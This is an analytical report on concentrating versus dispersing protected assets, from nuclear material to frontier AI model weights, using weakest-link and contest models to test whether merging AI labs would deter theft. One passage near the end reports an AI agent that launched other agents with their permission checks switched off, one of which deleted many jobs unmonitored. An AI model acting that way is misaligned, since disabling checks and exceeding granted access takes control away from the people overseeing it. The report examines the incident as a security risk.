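Governments have faced a similar choice with highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear bombs. A thief needs only enough for one bomb, so theft from any well-stocked site is close to a weakest-link loss. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of such material in 2012 and 22 in 2018. In the best-known removal, in 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about twenty bombs, from a factory in Kazakhstan to Tennessee.

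The stated reasons for consolidating nuclear material were fewer targets for thieves and lower costs. In the United States, cost became a much stronger reason after September 2001, when the Department of Energy required its sites to withstand stronger attacks. Every site with the most dangerous material had to meet the new standard, so the department could save a great deal by removing that material from a site. It removed the material that needed the highest security from Sandia's laboratory in New Mexico by 2008 and from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California by 2012. Consolidation also required spending, including about $550 million for a uranium store that opened at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee in 2010.

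Y-12 had some of the most expensive protection in the country, but in July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the wall of that store. They had no way into the store itself. The department's inspector general found broken cameras and guards who were used to false alarms. Guards inside the building heard hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance work.

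The political scientist Scott Sagan described this kind of failure in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he argued that more guards can mean less security. Each new guard might help a thief. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect someone else to respond, and managers who trust a larger force may take more risks, such as keeping material at a site they would otherwise consider unsafe.

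The insider problem is weakest-link loss applied to people. If each guard independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help a thief (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is willing is 1% with ten guards and nearly 10% with a hundred. The usual answer is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to handle the material alone. A thief then needs two accomplices in the right places, and an extra guard who watches a colleague makes theft harder. The rule works less well if the two are friends or if one has stopped watching. To reduce inattention, a manager can make a named person responsible for each alarm.

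Sagan's cases are also failures, and nobody can count the thefts that extra guards prevented, so the cases show that the danger is real but not how often it outweighs the benefit.

His argument also does not favour dispersal under weakest-link loss. Suppose one large store needs 100 guards and five small ones need 40 each. Dispersal doubles the number of possible insiders to 200, and the chance that at least one would help a thief rises from 10% to 18%. The argument would support dispersal better if the assets had separate value, because a corrupt guard at a small store could give away only a fifth of them.

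## When each site has its own owner

Most of the calculations so far assume a single defender who chooses the protection at every site, pays for it and bears any loss. If five companies own one site each, every company sets its own security budget and counts mainly its own losses. This can change their total spending even if every asset stays where it is. Separate owners spend too little in some models and too much in others.

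### The dikes of Anarchia

Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, which has no government. Each citizen owns a slice of the island and decides how high to build the dike along their own stretch of coast. If the sea comes over at any point, it floods everyone, so the lowest dike sets the protection for the whole island. Building higher than the lowest dike wastes money. But a citizen who builds lower than the others floods their own land too, so nobody can leave the work to the neighbours.

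Free riding is easier if protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when citizens pile sandbags on a shared wall. Each bag a neighbour adds makes the next one less necessary. Free riding is easier still under the best-shot rule. If several missile batteries surround a city and a single warhead is on its way, only the best battery matters, so the owners of the others could have saved their money.

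Hirshleifer found that citizens fall short of the best level by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people often behave so unselfishly in a disaster, when survival may depend on everyone doing their part. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the predictions on players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed them.

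The weakest-link rule on Anarchia differs slightly from the one in the earlier examples, where each site had its own independent chance of falling. A storm hits every dike at once, so a sixth dike as high as the other five adds no risk. The same is true of a single attacker who always finds the weakest site.

### Who pays

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems that several people maintain. Each owner stops spending when further effort would cost them more than it would save them, and ignores what that effort would save the others.

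Suppose a failure would cost owner A 10 and owner B 5, effort costs 1 per unit, and the system fails with probability e^(−*x*), where *x* is the protection that counts under the rule. Acting alone, A would want protection of 2.30 and B would want 1.61. The table applies Varian's formulas to these invented figures.

| Rule | Separate owners spend | Chance of failure | Best for the two together | Chance of failure |
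|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A 2.30, B nothing | 10% | 2.71 in total | 7% |
| Weakest link | 1.61 each | 20% | 2.01 each | 13% |
| Best shot | A 2.30, B nothing | 10% | 2.71 by one of them | 7% |

Under the sum and best-shot rules, the owner with more at stake pays for all the defence, while under the weakest-link rule, the owner with less at stake determines how safe both are. Separate ownership adds little to the total cost, meaning spending plus expected losses, in all three cases. It raises that total from 3.71 to 3.80 under the sum rule and from 6.03 to 6.22 under the weakest-link rule.

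Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to the sum rule, but the best-shot rule has another equilibrium, in which B spends 1.61 units and A spends nothing. Cutting the chance of failure from 20% to 10% would save A 1 unit. Under the sum rule, A could do this by adding only 0.69 units to B's effort, but under the best-shot rule it would have to spend the full 2.30 itself, which is more than it would save. The total cost in this equilibrium is 4.61 units, which fits Hirshleifer's finding that free riding does the most harm under the best-shot rule.

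The order in which owners act matters too. Under the sum rule, if A can commit first, it does best to spend nothing and leave B to pay for 1.61, which doubles the chance of failure. Varian therefore advises letting the owner with less to gain move first. Under the weakest-link rule, moving in turn helps. When both owners choose at once, any equal level of spending between zero and 1.61 is an equilibrium, so both may spend nothing because each expects the other to spend nothing. An owner who visibly spends 1.61 first can count on the other to match it.

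The number of owners has opposite effects under the two rules. If five identical owners would each lose 10, their total effort under the sum rule is still 2.30, although 3.91 would be best for the group, and the system fails 10% of the time instead of 2%. Under the weakest-link rule, each owner puts in 2.30, which is also best for the group. But real owners differ, and a larger group is more likely to include one for whom security is unusually expensive. That owner sets the level for everyone under the weakest-link rule, so reliability falls as the group grows, as Varian finds.

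Barbieri and Malueg add in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient if owners don't know each other's costs. Cheng (2005) shows in *Redundancy and Reliability* that free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable than one with fewer.

### When a neighbour's neglect spoils an investment

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. According to *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), the bag containing it began its journey in Malta on an airline with minimal security. Pan Am received the bag at Frankfurt and loaded it onto flight 103 in London. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because staff at both assumed the airline in Malta had already inspected it.

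*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem with two airlines that each decide whether to screen the bags their own passengers check in. Without screening, an airline has a 10% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of these bags, and a 20% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 95. The table gives the expected cost to each airline, with airline A's first.

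| | B screens | B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| A doesn't screen | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If B screens its bags, A should screen too, because screening costs A 95 and not screening costs it 100. If B doesn't screen, A shouldn't either, because screening would cost it 295 and not screening costs 280. So there are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does, and the second costs each airline almost three times as much.

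Let *p* be the chance of a loss from an airline's own bags, *q* the chance of a bomb from the other airline, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of screening. With a careful neighbour, screening is worth *p* × *L*, or 100. With a careless one, it is worthwhile only if

*c* < *p* × *L* × (1 − *q*)

which is 80 in the example. Screening is worth less here because one time in five the neighbour's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. If screening costs more than 100, neither airline does it whatever the other does, even though both would gain from a joint decision to screen at any cost up to 280.

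All of this assumes that a second bomb would do no further damage, as under weakest-link loss. Under additive loss, screening would be worth 100 to A whatever the neighbour did. The neighbour's failure to screen would still harm A, but it would no longer give A a reason to leave its own bags unscreened.

With more owners, the threshold depends on how far a single breach can spread. A bomb in a bag can destroy only one plane, but an intruder who gets into one computer on a network may be able to reach all the others. The table applies Kunreuther and Heal's formulas to the same figures.

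| Number of owners | Airlines: highest cost at which one owner invests alone | Computer network: highest cost at which one owner invests alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 81 | 41 |
| 10 | 82 | 13 |
| 20 | 82 | 1 |

An owner who secures one computer on a network of twenty neglected ones gains almost nothing, because an intruder will nearly always get in through one of the others. An owner can avoid this by cutting the connection. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of El Al, which screened bags transferred from other airlines as well as its own. An owner that can do this has reason to spend more on security when its neighbours are careless.

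### Tipping

If neglect is one of two equilibria, changing one owner's behaviour may be enough to change everyone's. In Heal and Kunreuther's example of three airlines, screening costs 85 for each of the first two and 200 for the third. The third is also the most dangerous to the others, with a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of them. At first no airline screens, and their expected losses are 433, 433 and 352.

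If the third airline doesn't screen, screening is worth only 63 to each of the others acting alone. Once the third airline screens, screening is worth at least 90 to each of the others, and they both start. The three airlines then have costs of 85, 85 and 200.

The third airline would not have screened first, because being the only one to screen would have left it 38 worse off. But the other two save 348 each, so they could pay it to start. Some groups of owners can make all the others follow by changing their own behaviour, and Heal and Kunreuther also prove that the cheapest such group to persuade contains no unnecessary members. When each owner's neglect does about the same harm to every other owner, a regulator can find the smallest group that would make the rest follow by starting with the owner whose neglect does the most harm to others, who may not be the owner with the most to lose.

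Tipping works only if losses are not simply additive, because otherwise one owner's decision doesn't change what screening is worth to another. It also requires a good deal of knowledge. In the example, a regulator who persuaded one of the two cheaper airlines instead would have changed nothing, because the third airline would still not screen and the other cheaper one would still find screening too expensive.

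### Pushing the attacker next door

The airline model treats a bomb in the luggage as if it struck at random, like a fire or a storm, but burglars choose their targets. Kunreuther and Heal point out that when one house has a visible alarm, burglars go to the neighbours instead. A hidden precaution protects the neighbours too. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ayres and Levitt (1998) of LoJack, a tracking device for stolen cars that thieves can't detect. Because any car might have one, LoJack protected everybody, and its buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Owners therefore have reason to buy too many visible alarms and too few hidden trackers.

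*Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* (Lou and Vorobeychik) works out how far the competition between owners can go. In its simplest model, each of *n* owners has one site worth *v* and chooses how much to cover it. Full coverage costs *c*. The attacker strikes the site with the lowest coverage, choosing at random if several tie. An owner loses nothing when the attacker strikes another owner's site.

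Suppose there are five owners, *v* is 10, *c* is 4, and every site has 80% coverage. Each owner has a one-in-five chance of being the target and an expected loss of 0.4. An owner that raised its coverage to 81% would spend another 0.04 and no longer be a target. The others reason the same way, so coverage rises until every site has a guard all the time. Nobody can then safely cut back, because the attacker would strike the site with the gap.

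Together the five owners spend 20 to prevent a loss of 10. A single defender of all five sites would leave them unguarded and accept the loss. Ten owners would spend 40 to prevent the same loss. In general, separate owners spend *n* × *c* / *v* times what a single defender would lose, as long as *v* is between *c* and *n* × *c*.

Lou and Vorobeychik also let each owner have several sites, and their formulas imply that merging most of the owners may achieve nothing. If there are twenty sites, each worth 10 and costing 1 to guard, twenty separate owners would guard every site, at a total cost of 20. Five owners with four sites each would do the same. Even two owners with ten sites each would guard everything, because each would be trying to send the attacker to the other. Only a single owner of all twenty sites would stop guarding them, and its cost would be 10.

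In the most general version of the model, an owner can also have a loss when the attacker strikes another site. The ratio of the two costs then levels off as the number of owners grows. In one example, every site that isn't attacked has a loss of 1, and the total cost with one owner per site is never more than twice the cost with a single defender. The wasted money still keeps growing, from 2 with ten owners to 92 with a hundred by the paper's formulas. The ratio obscures this because the unavoidable losses also grow with the number of sites and make up more and more of both totals.

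The attacker in these games always strikes, even when every site has a guard. If guarding every site made the attacker give up altogether, the extra spending might have a public benefit that the model leaves out.

### Two owners and an opportunist

Deck, Foster and Song (2012), in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, replace the guards with a lottery contest. The attacker sees the defences at two sites and concentrates its attack on one of them. Since it prefers the weaker site, the owners in effect bid against each other to avoid being the target, and their spending uses up much of what the sites are worth. An alliance that sets both defences spends less and leaves its members better off, even though attacks should succeed more often.

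A calculation made for this report illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose each site is worth 100 to both its owner and the attacker, and the attacker responds to the site's defence with the effort that maximises its own payoff. An attack on a site with defence *d* then succeeds with probability 1 − √(*d*/100).

| | Defence at each site | Chance that the attack succeeds | Total cost to the two owners |
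|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Alliance | 6.25 | 75% | 87.5 |
| Separate owners | 62 on average, at random between 25 and 75 | 25% | 150 |

Separate owners end up worse off than if neither had spent anything on defence. But neither gains by stopping alone, because it would become the target and lose 100, whereas it expects to lose 75 if it keeps spending.

In laboratory experiments, alliances earned more than separate defenders, as the theory predicts. But according to Deck and colleagues' 2012 paper, they also suffered fewer successful attacks, which contradicts the theory. The published version, *Defense Against An Opportunistic Challenger* (2015), reports that behaviour generally changed in the predicted directions, that attackers spent too much, and that defenders seemed to expect this and adjust. The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that alliances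 save money than to the claim that they let more attacks through.

The race also depends on whether the attacker can see the defences. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2024), in *The Attack-and-Defense Conflict with the Gun-and-Butter Dilemma*, describe a 2020 model by Bose and Konrad with several attackers and several defenders. The defenders compete to avoid being the weak target when the attackers can observe their efforts, and stop competing when the attackers can't. The earlier advice to publish a defence budget was for a single defender, and separate owners who all follow it may start a race.

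### What decides between too little and too much

An owner who ignores how its security affects other owners will spend too little if a breach at its site would also harm them, and too much if a strong defence there sends the attacker to their sites instead. Both effects can occur between the same two sites, so whether the owner spends too little or too much overall depends on which effect is larger.

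The earlier example has two sites worth 10 each and an attacker who picks a site in proportion to its vulnerability. It can include both effects if a breach also causes the other owner a loss equal to some share *h* of the victim's. This extension is again an original calculation.

| Share of the loss that the neighbour suffers, *h* | Chance of a successful attack, separate owners | Chance of a successful attack, one defender for both |
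|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 20% |
| One third | 15% | 15% |
| One half | 16% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Separate owners overspend when the harm to the neighbour is below the break-even point of one third, and underspend when it is above. The break-even point rises with the attacker's sensitivity to the defences. If the attacker ignores the defences, any harm to the neighbour leads to underspending. If the attacker is more sensitive and chooses between the sites according to the squares of their vulnerabilities, the break-even point rises to one half.

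Two companies that hold copies of the same model are near the bottom of the table, because a theft from either exposes both. Two competitors with different models may be near the top, or beyond the table's range, if a theft from one would drive customers to the other.

### Rules, liability and a joint defender

The right remedy depends on whether owners spend too little or too much on defence. The airlines spend too little, so a tax on those that don't screen would help. With two airlines and a screening cost of 95, Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives a tax of just over 15 on any airline that doesn't screen. Both would then screen, and neither would pay the tax. A law that requires screening has the same effect, and Congress passed one after September 2001. An airline association could achieve this without a law if its members refused bags from airlines that don't screen. But a tax or a minimum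 standard would do nothing for the owners in Lou and Vorobeychik's model, who already guard every site, and it could raise spending further in a race that stops short of full protection. Owners who spend too much need an agreed limit on defences. The limit might be fairly easy to enforce, since a defence has to be visible to divert the attacker.

Insurance helps less than one might expect because insurers normally pay for their own customer's loss, whoever caused it. An airline's premium therefore doesn't reflect the danger the airline creates for others. A single insurer for the whole industry would have a reason to charge for that danger.

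Liability can be hard to prove. After an explosion it may be impossible to tell whose bag held the bomb, and Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a court had held one party liable for another's losses because it hadn't invested in protection. The form of liability also matters. Varian shows that under the sum rule it is enough to make the owner who can prevent failures most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. This doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because an owner who expects full compensation has no reason to maintain its own dike. Under that rule, a court should set a standard of care and make only the owners who fall below it pay. In the example with A and B the standard would be 2.01, and B would raise its effort from 1.61 to meet it, because a failure would otherwise cost B 15 instead of 5.

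A joint defender can correct errors in either direction, which fits the earlier finding that central allocation beats two separate budgets. It doesn't have to move any assets to do this, so an argument for joint security is not by itself an argument for fewer sites. But the joint defender has to know each owner's costs and losses, which the owners may misstate, and it may want to leave a site exposed when the site's owner would rather protect it.

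The alliance in the lottery example also counts only its members' losses. It saves the two owners 62.5 but raises the chance of a successful attack from 25% to 75%. If each success caused outsiders losses of more than about 125, everyone together would be better off with the wasteful race than the alliance. To avoid this, a government would have to make the alliance pay for outsiders' losses.

None of these remedies reduces the number of sites an attacker can try. In the weakest-link contest described earlier, extra sites hurt even a defender who controlled all of them.

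## What the models say about frontier weights

Some people who work on AI policy want the leading American AI companies to merge their frontier work into a single project, or want the government to close all but the best of them. One reason they give is that this would make model weights harder to steal. A thief can now choose among several companies, whereas a single project would be the only target and would have all the guards.

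The argument that merging frontier AI projects would better protect their weights has four premises. First, stealing one company's model gives a thief most of what stealing all of them would. Second, a merged project would have stronger defences than the separate companies. Third, it would not expose more people and systems to attack than those companies did together. Fourth, attackers would not increase their effort enough to cancel the gain.

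Some critics of a single project think its effect on theft is unclear, because the weights would be harder to steal but also more worth stealing. They oppose the merger mainly because it would concentrate power in a project with close ties to the government and no domestic rival able to expose its misconduct or offer customers an alternative. Attack-and-defence models can be used to test the security argument, but not the objection about power.

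### How close the leading models are

The top public models are nearly equal in general ability. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its index of many benchmarks, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so one point represents a little under a month of progress. A thief who already had one of these models would gain little general ability by stealing the other.

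The thief would also gain little over what anyone can download for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with published weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap may be wider for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

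Unreleased models are probably more valuable targets than released ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses heavily for its own coding and other work and has no plans to release. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a general index, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers. A state that wanted to speed up its own AI research might care more about the second result.

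The gap may have grown by November. Axios reported that month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. No public information shows how close those models are to each other.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters for the first premise. Suppose a stolen model's value is proportional to its lead over the best free model. If three companies' models lead by 3, 3 and 2.5 months, a thief who steals the weakest gets 83% of the value of the best. If their unreleased models lead by 12, 6 and 6 months, a thief who steals from one of the two trailing companies gets half the value of the best. With three sites, those shares correspond to *g* of about 0.2 and 0.6, where *g* is the exponent that is 0 for weakest-link loss and 1 for additive loss.

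So the first premise holds well for public models, and moderately well even if one company has a large lead. But a large lead weakens the case for merging, because the leader is then the thief's best target. A government could level the defences by giving that company extra protection and leaving the others where they are.

### Two companies rated at or below level 3

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates but not states.

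Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since an outsider can miss secret protections as well as weaknesses. Reuters said it could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

Anthropic's documents support much the same conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, the company said its weight security protected against most attackers outside governments. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable means, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders in May 2025, according to its public record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Before then it had explicitly excluded only highly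 sophisticated insiders working for a state.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report from that month, finds that Anthropic makes the same exclusions there and states that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic therefore disputes its rating without claiming that it could keep out a capable state.

### Whether a merger would raise the level

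Pooling three companies' security budgets would not by itself take a project from SL3 to SL4. RAND's rough limit for the cost of an attack is $1 million at SL3 and $10 million at SL4. Suppose the largest operation a site can withstand grows in proportion to its spending on defence. Three companies that can each withstand a $1 million operation could then together build one site that withstands a $3 million operation. Reaching SL4 would take more than three times their combined budget.

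A government could add money, warnings from its intelligence agencies and experience in guarding secret sites. It could also give this help to separate companies, or require them to reach a higher level of security at their own expense. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the law should make them. They can hire some of the expertise themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Separately owned sites can also share the cost of designing defences.

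Competition is a better reason to expect more from a merged project. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company could accept a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a domestic competitor. A company also bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it has less reason than a government to pay for prevention. A single project would have no domestic competitors, but it would still have foreign ones, and if the merger led China to speed up its own work, the project might be just as reluctant to slow down.

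Government management does not guarantee good security either. Brundage recalls that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management.

If a merger did raise security from SL3 to SL4, the benefit would depend on who was trying to steal the weights. The project could keep out smaller states and most routine intelligence operations but still lose its weights to a top-priority operation by China, which has the means and, in a race, a strong motive. Merging would then do more to stop the weights spreading widely than to keep them from the main rival. Under the lottery rule, the extra defence would still reduce China's chance of success somewhat, but under the auction rule it would make no difference unless it raised the project's total defence above China's effort.

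### No confirmed theft, and what that is worth

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or two leaks by 2024, but weights can leak without an intruder. A year later, press accounts of the companies' low ratings still described theft as a possibility.

Intruders have gained access to things other than weights. In April 2026, contractors working for data-labelling firms used a flaw in a platform to get a key to several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was then restricted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and that Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but took no weights. In September, CBS News'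 *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence of safety, because the best thieves are the least likely to be caught. Suppose a theft by a leading intelligence agency has a one in ten chance of becoming public within two years (an invented figure). Someone who put the chance that such a theft had happened at 50% would lower it only to 47% after two years without news. The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen the weights, because they would be more likely to reveal the theft by selling the weights, publishing them or demanding a ransom.

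### Three hundred employees or a thousand

Some exposure depends on the number of organisations. Three companies have three sets of software to check, three login systems and three security teams that can make mistakes. If a merger combined them without adding staff or machines, an attacker would probably have fewer ways in.

Other exposure depends on the total number of people involved. A government that merged the companies to beat China might also expand the project greatly. If three companies with 100 employees each became one project with 1,000, there would be one security system instead of three, but an intelligence agency would have more than three times as many people to recruit or blackmail.

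How much that matters depends on how many of those people can reach the weights. The table again assumes each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help a thief.

| Share of staff who can reach the weights | Three companies, 300 staff: chance of at least one willing insider | One project, 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% |
| 3% | 0.9% | 3% |

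If 10% of the companies' staff had access, the project would have to limit access to 3% of its own staff to keep the risk the same. That seems achievable, because most people who use a model don't need a copy of its weights. In the year before April 2026, some 50,000 contract workers had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without holding the weights. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve each request for access to weights, so a thief would usually need more than one willing insider.

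AI agents can be insiders too. The commentary on the August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. No automated monitoring covered the agents, and the company learned about them only from the deletion. Nothing suggests that they tried to take weights, but a count of insiders that included only human staff would have missed them. A merged project with more computing power could run many more agents than the projects it replaced.

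The number of places that hold the weights may not fall either. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6 on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service. Versions for the US government run on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. If three companies merged and kept using the same cloud providers, a thief targeting those providers would have as many to choose from as before. Anthropic also expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

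The third premise would therefore hold for a merged project only if the project restricted access and hosting more tightly than the companies do now, which could slow its work and limit its sales.

### How much harder attackers would try

A merged project could combine the companies' computing power and build a better model, which would be worth more to a thief. The earlier contest models give a rough idea of how much more it would have to be worth to cancel the security advantage of having a single site. The comparison starts with three weakest-link sites, where success is worth 200 to the defender and 40 to the attacker. In the auction contest, a single site does as badly as those three once the attacker's prize triples to 120. In the lottery contest, the prize has to reach about 172, or 4.3 times its original value.

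If the prize again equals the lead over free models, those figures mean the merger would have to extend a three-month lead to about nine months in the auction, or thirteen in the lottery. Merging two or three companies of similar strength would not obviously do that. The defender would also value a longer lead more and presumably guard it better, which raises the break-even point further.

The prize could grow for other reasons. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as developers close off other ways to copy or misuse their models, such as distillation. A single government project that sold less access would probably have the same effect. It might also look like a military programme, and a rival state might then make it its top target even if the model were no better.

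Timing could matter as much as effort, because a merger might draw serious attacks before the new defences were ready. In AISI's tests, models have broken into a simulated company network without help, which weakens the argument that stealing an early model does little harm because it is not yet dangerous and soon becomes obsolete.

### A thief and a saboteur

The two cases below are original calculations using the lottery rule. Three companies each have a defence of 10. A rival state wants any frontier model, so it needs to get into at least one company. A saboteur wants to disable every frontier model, so it needs to succeed at all three. Each attacker has a total effort of 30, which it splits equally among the three companies or, if they merge into one project with a defence of 30, concentrates on that project.

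| What changes | Thief, three companies | Thief, one project | Saboteur, three companies | Saboteur, one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Each model has separate value (average share lost) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The companies share every weakness | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The project's defence is only 10 | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 75% |
| The project has ten ways in, each with a defence of 10 | 87.5% | 93% | 12.5% | 93% |
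| Attack effort on the project doubles | 87.5% | 67% | 12.5% | 67% |
| Attack effort on the project rises sevenfold | 87.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| The project's defence rises sevenfold, to 210 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The merger helps against the thief even if the project is defended no better than a single company, because three companies give the thief three separate chances. The second premise is therefore unnecessary here. The merger still helps if attack effort doubles.

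The merger hurts if the project grows large enough to have ten ways in. This row describes the project with 1,000 employees, if every hundred employees add a way in and their own defence. The total defence is then 100 instead of 30, but the thief has ten chances instead of three. So if the companies fail independently, whether the merger helps against a thief depends mainly on whether it reduces the number of ways to reach the weights.

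It is doubtful that attacks on the three companies would succeed or fail independently, because the same intelligence agency would probably use the same tools against all three, and the companies buy some of the same software and equipment. If a method that works at one company works at all of them, merging the companies without strengthening their defence achieves nothing. The decision whether to merge then depends on the second premise. At SL3, the companies may well be in this position against the most capable states, because the defences of all three are too weak.

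Separate companies do better against the saboteur in every row except the ties. To make up for the loss of two independent targets, the project would need seven times the companies' combined defence. This case depends on whether the surviving companies could replace the ones that failed. Their models would be of similar ability, but they might not have enough spare chips to serve the failed companies' customers. If they had no spare chips, the loss would be additive and the merger would make no difference.

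The companies might also share the weakness that the saboteur attacks. If they rent machines from the same cloud provider or depend on the same power supply, three companies may offer little more protection than one.

A merged project could spread its machines and copies of the weights over three locations to limit sabotage. With a defence of 10 at each, the saboteur's chance of success would fall back to 12.5%, but the thief's would return to 87.5%. An encrypted backup that is never run would expose the weights less than a running copy, but it would not replace wrecked machines.

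### If no site can stop a state

Some security experts believe that no security measures would let an AI company keep out a determined state. An attacker has many ways to try and needs to succeed only once. Iran had taken serious steps to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the malicious software Stuxnet still sabotaged it. Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars, which is also RAND's rough limit for an SL5 operation.

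In the models, this view means that the chance of theft by such a state is 100% whether there is one site or three, so a merger can't reduce it. The choice of whether to merge should then depend on the risk from weaker thieves and saboteurs. If a merger produced a better model, it would only give the state more to steal.

Brundage accepts that protecting every secret from such attackers is too hard but thinks protecting weights is feasible. The weights are a very large file, and few people need to handle it directly. A company could keep it in a heavily guarded datacentre, let only approved kinds of data through the cables, and require several people to agree before any copy leaves. Users and most researchers would send questions in and get answers back.

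He compares this with nuclear weapons, which many people would like to steal and which governments have guarded well while keeping them ready for use. He also cites the secret keys that underpin secure websites. Some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them while billions of people rely on the system. In both cases there are few items to protect and few people need to handle them, and he wants the same for weights.

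Publicly released models have only a short lead over free ones, which makes the size of the weights file more useful as a defence. If a model takes up two terabytes and a free one will match it in 90 days, a thief who can smuggle out less than about 22 gigabytes a day will finish the copy too late to gain much. For an unreleased model with a one-year lead, the limit would have to be about 5.5 gigabytes a day. Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. But a network limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, and even an outdated copy would lack the company's safeguards.

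Parts of Brundage's plan also depend on technology that was not ready when he wrote. He considers confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, one of the most important pieces, but says it did not yet work for full-size models and nobody had tested it enough. The December 2026 ratings suggest that the companies are still far from his goal, but they don't show that it is impossible, since no company claims to have built the whole system and seen it fail.

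Brundage's proposal doesn't clearly favour one project or several. Every site would need its own guards and inspections, but all the companies could use the same research on chips and secure software, which he wants governments to help pay for. Three companies could each keep their weights in their own datacentre of this kind, or share a guarded building, and still compete.

### Inputs without measured values

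Only the gaps between public models are measured regularly, and those measurements are benchmark scores, which may not reflect what a spy agency wants. An SL rating does not give the probability that a site will be breached. No published figure shows how that probability changes with another $100 million of defence, or whether the lottery or the auction model describes the change better. The effort a state makes against each company is also unknown, as is the extra effort a merger would provoke.

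Some of the missing figures exist but are secret. Each company knows how many people and agents can reach its weights and how far its best unreleased model is ahead of its public one. The caveats to six of the ten security measures in Anthropic's August report are redacted. A government considering a merger could demand this information from all the companies and compare it.

It could also measure how independent the companies' failures are, which both cases above depend on heavily. The same team of testers could attack every company and record which methods worked where. If one method worked against all of them, the companies would need a better defence whether or not they merged. If each was breached through a different mistake, that would strengthen both the case for giving a thief fewer chances and the case for making a saboteur succeed several times.
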